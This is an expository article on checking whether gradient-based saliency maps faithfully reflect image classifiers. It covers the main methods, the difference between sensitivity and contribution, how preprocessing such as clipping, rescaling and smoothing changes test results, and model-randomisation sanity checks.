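# Checking whether gradient-based saliency maps are faithful: proxy tests, preprocessing and more direct tests

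## What a gradient saliency map says and why it is hard to check

A saliency map gives every feature of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a score for how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. Software usually draws the scores over the input as a heat map. Developers use these maps to find faults, such as an image classifier that recognises cats by the grass they sit on, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis. Gradient-based maps compute their scores from the model's derivatives. Deep-learning libraries already compute derivatives to train networks, so making a map takes little computation, often a single backward pass through the network.

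For these purposes a map has to be faithful, meaning that its scores reflect what the model computes. Checking this is harder than producing the map, partly because common maps do not all measure the same thing.

### The main maps

An image classifier turns an input x, a long list of pixel values, into one score per class. S(x) is the score for the class of interest, normally the raw score before the softmax step converts all the scores into probabilities. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the plain gradient map to deep image classifiers and used the raw score. They justified this choice, for a related experiment, by noting that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

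The plain gradient map is the list of partial derivatives

∂S/∂xᵢ

with one entry per feature: the rate at which the score changes when feature i changes slightly and everything else stays put. Simonyan and colleagues argued for it by way of a linear model, S(x) = w·x + b, where they took the size of a weight as the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. They then took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The result is an unsigned map. A signed map would keep the difference between evidence for the class and evidence against it.

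Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Multiplying the gradient by the input began as a way of making maps look sharper, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. An odd side effect is that a feature with the value zero always scores zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly finds a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, the map will never highlight the ball.

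Both maps rely on the derivative at a single point, and a function can be flat there after a steep climb. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. Between x = 0 and x = 2 the function rises from 0 to 1, but it levels off at x = 1, so at x = 2 the gradient is 0 and the only feature there is gets no credit. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along a straight line from a reference input x′ (often a black image) to x, and multiplies by the distance:

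(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the one-variable case, starting from 0, the average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, which is the whole change. In general, the scores of integrated gradients add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 gradient computations approximates the integral.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of n noisy copies of the input:

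(1/n) · Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a normal distribution N(0, σ²)

Here M is usually the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found that a pixel's derivative can change sharply between images that a person cannot tell apart, and they conjectured that these changes cause the speckle in gradient maps. Saliency maps belong to a wider group called attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a recent survey of these methods, explains that if the maps keep their signs, the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of S. If the maps are converted to absolute values before averaging, the average is no longer the gradient of any blurred model.

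Guided backpropagation alters the calculation itself. Ordinary backpropagation carries a derivative R back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active. The guided version also drops R when it is negative:

R · 1[R > 0] · 1[unit active]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the rule as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, state it. The output is in general no longer the derivative of S, so one cannot read it as a rate of change.

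Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, which holds a stack of coarse grids A₁, A₂, … that each respond to some pattern. It weights each grid by the average derivative of the score over the grid's Z cells, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

ReLU(Σₖ wₖAₖ), with wₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

For ResNet-50, a common image network, the grid is only 7 by 7 (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*). Grad-CAM maps look smooth because interpolation stretches this grid over the picture.

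### Sensitivity and contribution

These maps can disagree without any of them being wrong, even for a model with only two features. One example is the model f = 3a + b, which outputs 8 when a = 1 and b = 5.

| Map | Score of a | Score of b | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 3 | 1 | a |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | a |
| Gradient times input | 3 | 5 | b |
| Integrated gradients, reference input (0, 0) | 3 | 5 | b |
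| Integrated gradients, reference input (0, 4) | 3 | 1 | a |

(Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM are missing because the model has no ReLU units and no convolutional layer.)

The gradient correctly ranks a first for sensitivity, which is how strongly the output reacts to a small change, because raising a by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, while the same step in b adds only 0.1. Gradient times input correctly ranks b first for contribution, which is how much of the output a feature accounts for, because b accounts for 5 of the 8. Contribution also depends on the reference input. Measured from (0, 4), b has changed by only 1 and accounts for only 1 unit of the change in output, so a ranks first again. Anyone testing a saliency map therefore has to state which of these quantities the test is about and, for contribution, which reference input it uses.

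Ancona and colleagues make the same distinction, using the terms "local" and "global". They illustrate it with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra coin would return more in the second investment. But an investor with 1,000 in the first and 10 in the second will get 1,050 from the first and 100 from the second. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts the distinction and concludes that local and global maps should be compared separately.

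For any linear model, each feature's integrated gradients score is its weight times the difference between its input and reference values, because the derivative is the same at every point of the path. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly include an extra α in the integral, which adds a factor of one half to this result. With that factor, the scores in the example would be 1.5 and 2.5, which add up to 4, although the output changed by 8. The error halves every score, so it doesn't change their ranking.

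When features interact, even the question of how much each one contributes has no single answer. Sarpong and Commey use the example f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference input, integrated gradients attributes 1/2 of the output to each feature. With (1, 0), it attributes all of the output to x₂, because only x₂ has changed. Different methods can also give different answers for the same reference input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), starting from (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller value all along the path. The Shapley-Shubik method, which switches features on one at a time and averages over all the orders, attributes 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

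### Faithfulness, plausibility and the eye

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a sensible-looking explanation that is unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

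Looking at a map tests its plausibility, which can differ greatly from its faithfulness. In Fel's example, if a network identifies cats by grass, the faithful map highlights the grass, and a viewer who expects to see the cat will rate the map poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Some maps even look much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

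Much of the early evidence for gradient maps was visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 random images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or integrated gradients, where "coherent" meant that the highlights fell on the object and not the background. They explained that they judged the maps by eye, following earlier work, because there was no ground truth. They also acknowledged that the speckle in a raw gradient map might be accurate, since the network may really depend on scattered pixels. Their comparison is therefore good evidence that SmoothGrad makes cleaner pictures, but it doesn't show whether the smoothing removed noise or information.

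Scoring saliency maps against human annotations, rather than judging them by eye, still doesn't establish whether they are faithful. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects for the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had more than image labels to learn from. That is respectable for a by-product of classification, and it means that large gradients often fall on or near the object. But a map with a better box score isn't necessarily more faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. If the network uses the leaf, scoring the map against a box around the butterfly penalises it for correctly including the leaf.

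User studies have the same problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn when to trust the model, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

But they also caution that any map must lose information, because it compresses a complicated function into one number per feature, and that a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would therefore ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

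### One word, several measurements

Sarpong and Commey, whose survey draws on 105 works, write that researchers have measured faithfulness in "several inequivalent ways". Some researchers remove the top-scoring features and record how far the output falls. Others test for completeness, which means checking whether the scores add up to the change in output from the reference input. A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the scores are used to predict how random shifts to the input change the output.

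In the running example, the choice of test determines which method looks better. Setting the top-ranked feature to 0 lowers the output by 3 for the gradient, which ranks a first, and by 5 for gradient times input, which ranks b first, so gradient times input does better. It also does better on completeness, because its scores add up to the full output of 8, while the gradient's add up to 4. Infidelity favors the gradient. Lowering b by 1 lowers the output by 1, as the gradient predicts, whereas the gradient times input score of 5, used the same way, is five times too large. The tests disagree even though this model is simple enough to understand completely. The conflict goes away when each method is tested on what its scores are meant to measure. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* describes a variant of infidelity for contribution scores, in which features are shifted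 all the way to their reference values. Under that variant, gradient times input is exact and the gradient is inaccurate.

Sarpong and Commey trace such conflicts to five choices that users of these methods rarely see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference input
- the path from the reference input to the actual one
- the distribution of the perturbations
- the rule, in some methods, for passing a fixed total back through the layers

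Two methods that differ in these choices can disagree about a prediction even when neither is wrong, and such a disagreement reveals little about the model. Disagreement is common in practice. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

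### Why there is no answer key

For f = 3a + b, any map can be checked against the weights once we have decided what question the map should answer. An ordinary trained network's weights are also available, and its derivatives are as exact as the computer's arithmetic, but we have no independent list of the features the network relied on. Training doesn't produce such a list because it only rewards correct labels, and people cannot supply one afterwards, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg give.

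Without that list, a surprising result has too many possible causes. If a map of a cat photograph highlights the grass, either the network uses the grass or the map is wrong. Painting the grass grey doesn't settle which, because a drop in the score may only mean that the network wasn't trained on photographs with grey holes in them. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between the effects of altering the data, a faulty model and a faulty map.

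They dealt with this by starting from axioms, properties that any reasonable map should have, and looking for the method that satisfies them. This has only partly worked. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that later work found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and they give four sets of axioms that each single it out within a class of methods. Such theorems clarify what one accepts in choosing the method. They don't determine which reference input to use, and because they apply equally to every network, they don't show whether a particular map of a particular network is a good guide to that network.

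That leaves proxy tests, which measure something that should accompany faithfulness. Three are common. The first replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes, as it should if it depends on what the network learned. The second removes features in the order of their scores and records how the output changes. The third removes the top-scoring features from the training data too, trains a new model on what is left, and checks whether accuracy falls further than it does after removing the same number of features at random.

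## Preparing the input and the map: what shifting, rescaling and smoothing change

Before a proxy test produces a score, software has usually changed the input once and the map several times. A typical pipeline shifts and scales the pixel values, computes the raw map, merges its colour channels, drops the signs, caps extreme values, rescales the result to a fixed range, and perhaps blurs or enlarges it. These steps have sensible reasons, but they discard information, and some change which feature ranks first.

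### Shifting and scaling the input

Networks tend to train better on inputs centred near zero, so developers often subtract a constant from every pixel and divide by another. The subtraction need not affect the model's behaviour, because changing a bias term can compensate for it. In the running example, f = 3a + b with a = 1 and b = 5, subtracting 1 from both inputs and adding 4 to the bias gives inputs of 0 and 4 and the model 3a + b + 4. The output is still 8 and the gradient is still (3, 1). But gradient times input changes from (3, 5) to (0, 4), so a's score drops from 3 to 0 even though the model's output is unchanged for every case.

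Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the effect of shifting the input to an image classifier. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for pixel values from −1 to 0, keeping the same weights w but changing each first-layer bias from b to b − w·m, where m is the shift. The two networks give the same output for every digit. They argued that a reliable method should therefore give the same map for both, and named this requirement input invariance.

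| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Shift in a checkered pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, PatternNet | unchanged | unchanged |
| Gradient times input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero as reference input | changes | changes |
| Integrated gradients, black image as reference input | unchanged | changes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | changes | changes |
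| PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged |

PatternNet and PatternAttribution use the training data to estimate which input patterns drive each neuron. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the output score among the inputs of each layer in turn. SmoothGrad behaves like the method whose maps it averages.

Using the black image keeps the map unchanged under the uniform shift because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which moves from 0 to −1 with the data. A checkered shift changes pixels by different amounts, which a single value can't match, so the checkered pattern appears in the map. They also designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the map of a digit.

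They call such maps misleading. But the maps that changed all measure contribution, which depends on the reference input, and the shift changed what that input depicts. Zero is black when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but white when they run from −1 to 0. Shifting the reference input together with the data restores the original integrated gradients scores for any constant shift. In the running example, moving the reference input from (0, 0) to (−1, −1) restores the scores (3, 5). The experiment therefore shows that "zero" and "black" are incomplete descriptions of a reference input, not that integrated gradients misrepresents the model. Gradient times input can't be corrected this way, because it always measures from zero.

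*Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the ambiguity. It describes its reference input as a black image of zeros, but adds that for its ImageNet models these zeros correspond to grey because they apply after normalisation.

Dividing a feature by a constant, by contrast, changes the gradient but not gradient times input. If b is measured in units five times larger, its value falls to 1 and its weight rises to 5. Gradient times input stays at (3, 5), but the gradient goes from (3, 1) to (3, 5), so b now ranks first. This matters a lot for a table with one column in years and another in dollars, but little for photographs, where all the pixels in a channel share one scale.

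### Channels, signs and outliers

A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, but a heat map shows only one number per pixel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, mention two other rules, the average and the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). For a pixel with derivatives of 3 for red, −3 for green and 0 for blue, the largest absolute value is 3, the norm is about 4.2 and the average is 0. The average is correct for a pixel that gets evenly brighter, but it misses a large effect when the pixel turns from green to red, since adding 1 to red and taking 1 from green raises the score by 6. For contribution maps, the sum of the three channels is the natural choice because it preserves the total.

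Preprocessing can also remove a map's signs. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it, because gradient methods produce signed values while methods like Grad-CAM produce only positive ones. This makes the maps comparable in form, but it no longer separates evidence for the output from evidence against it. Suppose b is −5 instead of 5 in the running example. The output is −2, and gradient times input gives (3, −5), which is the correct contribution of each input. The absolute values rank b first. Setting b to 0 then raises the output from −2 to 3, so a deletion test that rewards a fall in the output will give the map a worse score. Squaring gives the same ranking as the absolute value but increases the relative differences between values.

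The case for dropping the sign is stronger for the plain gradient. A negative derivative means that brightening the pixel would lower the score, which doesn't tell us whether the pixel, as it is, supports the class. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests maps on models with a planted trigger, a pattern that controls the prediction. All three gradient-based methods it examined did better with absolute values on every dataset. It would be a mistake to use absolute values in other tests without checking their effect, since they can also determine whether a method passes a randomisation test.

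Clipping caps the most extreme values in a map. Smilkov and colleagues found that a handful of pixels have much higher gradients than the average, and that without a cap the map may look almost entirely black. They capped values at the 99th percentile. This is harmless for display, but in a 224 by 224 image it leaves the top 500 or so pixels tied, and a deletion test removes these pixels first. Their order then depends on how the software breaks ties. Ranking the pixels before clipping avoids this problem.

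### Rescaling to a common range

Min-max scaling, the usual way to put maps on one scale, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. A map with the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 10 becomes roughly 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1. The one extreme pixel squeezes the other scores into a narrow range near zero, and the first pixel's small score becomes exactly zero. The distortion is worse for signed maps. The values −2, 0 and 2 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a pixel with no effect gets a middling score and the strongest evidence against the output gets zero.

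Binder and colleagues propose dividing by the root of the average second moment instead:

Aᵢ / √((1/N) · Σⱼ Aⱼ²)

where A is the map and N its number of pixels. The average squared score is then 1. The four values above become about 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 2.00. The small ones are still hard to see, so this is no cure for a dark picture, but zero stays zero and every ratio survives. That is why they prefer it to the more familiar standard deviation, which measures distance from the map's mean. The mean has no particular meaning in these maps, whereas zero stands for no contribution.

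Their other argument concerns stability. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map by its largest absolute value, but the maximum is an unstable statistic. For draws from a normal distribution, it keeps growing as the sample grows. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, suppose every score is 0.2 except for one pixel at 10. If that pixel rises to 20, dividing by the maximum halves all the other scores, whereas the root of the second moment rises by only about 7%. When maps are divided by their maximum, a test that compares two models' maps by their values could therefore register a large change even though only one pixel has changed. Binder and colleagues distinguish scaling maps for the human eye from scaling them for comparison.

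Whether any of this affects a test depends on which properties of the map the test uses. Min-max scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't affect a Spearman rank correlation or a deletion curve. It can affect the mean squared error and SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images. The insensitivity of rank-based tests is also a drawback. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) reports heavily overlapping scores for different methods on three such tests, including deletion, and notes that maps with very different magnitudes and amounts of noise can score alike.

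### Smoothing

Smoothing can change the order of the scores and raise test results considerably. SmoothGrad smooths by averaging, while other methods blur the finished map or filter the gradient before making the map.

Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet and compared their maps of the same image. SmoothGrad's maps agreed better across the two networks than plain gradient maps did, but they differed more from the gradient of the network they were supposed to explain. This is consistent with their upper bound on the distance from the original gradient, which grows in proportion to the noise level σ. They conclude that someone looking for a general pattern in the data should value stability across networks, while someone debugging one model's mistake should stay closer to the gradient.

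No setting of the noise level σ is neutral, because σ determines which scale of detail remains in the map. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the combination of gradient and Gaussian noise as a band-pass filter, since taking a derivative amplifies fine detail and averaging removes the finest. Maps of the same image made at different noise levels are inconsistent, and the values of some pixels change sign.

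*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) presents FORGrad, a method that chooses the amount of smoothing by optimisation. A Fourier transform splits the gradient into waves, from broad to fine. FORGrad removes the waves above a cut-off frequency, converts the rest back into an image and computes the map from it. It sets the cut-off separately for each network and each saliency method, by trying values from 224 (no filtering) downwards on 1,280 ImageNet images and keeping the one with the highest average insertion score minus deletion score. Deletion is the removal test, in which the class probability should fall fast. Insertion adds the pixels to an empty image in the same order, and the probability should rise fast.

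The table gives results for ResNet-50 on another 1,280 images. The first column shows results with removed pixels set to zero, and the other two come from a further run that replaced them with random noise. High insertion scores and low deletion scores are good.

| Method | Insertion minus deletion (zero) | Insertion (noise) | Deletion (noise) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
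| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.23 → 0.33 | 0.08 → 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.31 → 0.34 | 0.13 → 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.07 |

The gains in the first column are large. For comparison, RISE, which masks the image at random hundreds or thousands of times, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, while the filtered gradient took about one second. However, two variants of SmoothGrad that already scored 0.36 barely changed, and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, integrated gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. In the noise columns, nearly all the improvement came from insertion. Of the seven methods in that run, deletion scores got worse for five, stayed level for one and improved for one.

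Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, blurred the finished maps. They arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured what share of a map's positive scores fell on the image of the class being explained. On VGG11, an older convolutional network, blurring made this share much larger for integrated gradients and gradient times input. With a kernel 257 pixels wide, wider than each of the four images, integrated gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM.

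A small example shows how blurring can have this effect. Suppose the right image contains two pixels with scores of 1 and −0.8, and a wrong image contains two with −1 and 0.8. The right image holds 1 of the 1.8 units of positive score, or 56%. If blurring averages the scores within each image, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, and the right image's share rises to 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging gives 0.9 for both images, and the share drops to 50%.

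### Noise or fine detail?

The filter may produce these improvements by removing noise that the network's architecture puts into the gradient, or by fitting the maps to tests that reward smooth regions. Smilkov and colleagues left the question open, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which also uses SmoothGrad, still calls it uncertain.

Muzellec and colleagues favour the first reading and trace the fine detail to the layers that shrink the image. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window, so the backward pass sends the whole derivative to that value's position. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling in ResNet-50, the gradients contained much less fine detail. Gradients from an untrained ResNet-50 had about as much fine detail as those from a trained one, so training can't be the cause. The filter also helped less on a vision transformer,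 which has no max-pooling.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) agree that the architecture matters but draw the opposite conclusion. They trained otherwise identical networks with smoothed versions of ReLU and found that the smoother the function, the less fine detail the gradient had. In their view, the speckle reflects the network's own sharp transitions, so a method that removes it describes a different, smoother function. They measure this "explanation gap" by how much a method changes the average spatial frequency of the gradient map. For a small ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowered that frequency from 0.390 to 0.286. For a network with a smoothed ReLU, where there was little speckle to remove, the frequency fell only from 0.202 to 0.196. This measure can't settle the disagreement, however, because the plain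 gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

An example from Herdt and colleagues helps to show what is in dispute. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves across an image two pixels at a time, multiplying each two-by-two block by the weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. If the output is the sum of the results, the gradient is −1 at one pixel in each block and 1 at the other three. The architecture causes this pattern, but the pattern is accurate, because raising a pixel marked −1 by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1. Blurring the gradient gives every pixel a value of 0.5. The blurred map correctly predicts that raising a whole block by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2, but it is wrong about the effect of changing any one pixel.

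Fine detail in a saliency map can be accurate even if it comes from the network's architecture. Smoothing makes the map show the effect of each region instead of each pixel, which is often more useful for a photograph. The fine detail could still be uninformative if the derivative describes the model's response only to changes too small to matter.

Muzellec and colleagues ran a similar test, using the gradient to predict how the output responds to a change in the input. A filtered gradient did nearly as well as the original, while shuffled, random and all-zero gradients did much worse. This is good evidence that filtering keeps useful information. The test can show whether the discarded fine detail matters only if some of the input changes are fine-grained, because in a linear prediction the gradient's fine detail contributes nothing to the response to a smooth change. A sharper test would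 apply both fine-grained and smooth changes, in several realistic sizes, and compare the two gradients on each. If the full gradient predicts the response to fine-grained changes better, the filter has removed real sensitivity.

Another approach is to filter maps that contain no information about the model and see whether their scores rise too. Muzellec and colleagues compared maps of random blobs with maps of the same pixels scattered over the image. The scattered maps scored 0.041 for insertion minus deletion and the blobs −0.018, so smoothness alone doesn't raise this score. But a blob in a random place often misses the object, whereas a blurred map may score higher because it is roughly in the right area. Blurring the output of an edge detector, or the map of an untrained network, would be a stricter control.

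Choosing the cut-off with one test and judging it with another would also help. FORGrad's main results use the same score for both, and using separate images doesn't prevent the filter from fitting that score's biases. Another test, μFidelity, checks whether the summed scores of random sets of pixels track the fall in output when those pixels are removed. Filtering changed μFidelity results little, with the gradient going from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues explain this as a bias of μFidelity towards fine detail, since their scattered random maps scored 0.31 on it and the blobs 0.14. That seems plausible, but it means that whether the filter looks useful still depends on the choice of test.

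For gradient times input, Rao and colleagues found no systematic gain from blurring on ResNet18, or on VGG11 once it had batch normalisation, layers that centre the values passing through the network. They suggest that the centring scrambles the signs of the contributions. If smoothness alone raised scores on their grid test, blurring should have helped on these networks, so the gains on the original VGG11 probably reflect a real surplus of positive evidence. However, in a variant of the test where the network processes each image separately, so that the other three cannot affect the score, blurring wrongly spread scores across the borders onto pixels that could not have mattered.

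Herdt and colleagues changed only how derivatives pass back through the network's strided convolutions, without altering its predictions. This removed the checkerboard pattern from maps of hidden layers. With DeepLift, a method that compares activations with those for a reference input, insertion improved by 0.84% on average while deletion got 16.2% worse. Results were similarly mixed when they replaced the strided convolutions themselves. They suggested that the original network may rely on some pixels more than on their neighbours, in which case part of the checkerboard pattern reflected that reliance.

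The evidence supports smoothing when the question is about regions, but it doesn't support treating everything that smoothing removes as noise. The most direct test would be to train a network to depend on a known fine-grained pattern and then smooth its map, because a filter that removes only noise should leave the pattern in place. The answer may also vary with the data. *READ* (2026), a method for video models, has a post-processing stage that includes several corrections and normalisations. This stage improved all three faithfulness scores on the video dataset Kinetics-400, but it lowered the timing score from 0.174 to 0.154 on another video dataset, Something-Something v2.

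### Enlarging the map and recording the steps

Maps from hidden layers are smaller than the input, so software enlarges them to the input's size, usually by bilinear interpolation. On a ResNet-50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 1,024 pixels. A deletion test that removes single pixels has to rank those 1,024, and the ranking comes from the interpolation formula rather than from the model. Removing patches the size of a cell avoids this problem. Herdt and colleagues point out that enlarging a map also assumes that a hidden layer's activity at one spot concerns the same spot in the input.

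*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) is a good model for reporting such choices. Its pipeline takes the absolute values of brain-scan maps because the size of an effect matters more than its direction in that task. It smooths the maps with a kernel 4 mm wide at half its height, which the paper says is meant to soften the penalty for scores just outside the correct region. It also scales the maps to the 99th percentile, to make people and methods comparable, and applies a cut-off there to reduce visual noise. Because the paper gives its reason for smoothing, readers know that this step serves the test and can ask how the methods would rank without it.

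To repeat the processing, someone else would need:

- the shift and scale applied to the input, and the reference input in original pixel values
- the rule for merging colour channels
- whether the map is signed, and if not, whether the signs went before or after any averaging or smoothing
- the clipping percentile and the rescaling formula, and whether they apply per image or across the dataset
- the type and width of any filter, how the authors chose it, and on which images and which test
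- the interpolation method and the original size of the map
- the order of all these steps

The raw signed map is also worth saving, because nobody can recover the signs or the clipped values from the finished picture. With the raw map, anyone can rerun a test under different processing choices and see whether the ranking of methods holds.

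## Randomising the model, and how absolute values can decide the result

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test, which checks whether a saliency map changes when random numbers replace the model's trained weights. The test takes little compute and, unlike a removal test, leaves the image intact. However, it measures the similarity between the two maps, and for integrated gradients and gradient times input this can be close to 1 or close to 0, depending on whether the comparison keeps the signs or takes absolute values.

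### How the test works

The tester computes a map for the trained network, randomises some of the weights, computes the map again for the same image and class, and measures how similar the two maps are. Adebayo and colleagues did this in two ways. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and moves towards the input, randomising one more layer at each step until every weight is random. This shows how the map changes as the network loses everything it learned. Layer-by-layer randomisation randomises one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which helps to find which layers the map depends on.

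They applied both to Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, randomising the network block by block in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, and trained each on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and, for the small convolutional network, a standard deviation of 0.01. A uniform distribution gave the same results.

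Another test randomises the data instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and trained small networks until each matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images. Because these labels were unrelated to the images, each network could only memorise them, and it did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. An advantage of this test is that both networks have trained weights. But a reviewer of the paper pointed out that the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise that image. A faithful map could then stay much the same, so an unchanged map is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness here than in the weight test.

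To compare maps they used four similarity measures:

- Spearman rank correlation of the signed scores
- Spearman rank correlation of the absolute values
- SSIM
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the direction of the edges in each small block of a picture

They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, because these measures suit natural images. To calibrate all four measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise. Every measure came out within 0.002 of zero, so a high value is unlikely to arise by chance. However, the two maps in a randomisation test, unlike a map and random noise, come from the same image and architecture. The calibration doesn't measure how much similarity this alone produces.

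### Which maps changed

| Map | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | changes a lot | changes a lot |
| Grad-CAM | changes a lot | changes, with more disconnected highlights |
| Guided backpropagation | almost unchanged | changes, but still highlights plausible parts of the image |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | signs change, outline of the object remains | signs change, outline of the object remains |

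The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues also made a guided backpropagation map for a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray, then randomised every weight and made the map again for the same X-ray. The two maps are virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who found the first convincing would be equally convinced by the second, even though the randomised network can't estimate age.

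They compared such maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without any trained model, and found a strong resemblance. To explain it, they analysed a very small network that slides a 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies ReLU at every position and adds up the results. The derivative for a pixel is

∂S/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ · wₖₗ

where k and l run from −1 to 1, w holds the filter's weights, and a is 1 where the ReLU unit is active and 0 where it isn't. In a flat area of the image, all nine units around a pixel see the same thing, so they are all active or all inactive, and the derivative is either the sum of the weights or 0. Near an edge some are active and some aren't, which gives a different value. Edges therefore stand out in the gradient map whatever the weights are.

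Three reviewers thought the paper made too much of the resemblance between the saliency maps and an edge detector's output. One noted that the two are only somewhat similar and that the differences could reflect the model. Another said the resemblance was no surprise, since neural networks do process edges. The third argued that the small network really is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map that shows edges may be an accurate description of it. These are fair objections to treating edges as a sign of failure, but they don't answer the case against guided backpropagation, which is that its edges stay the same when the network changes completely.

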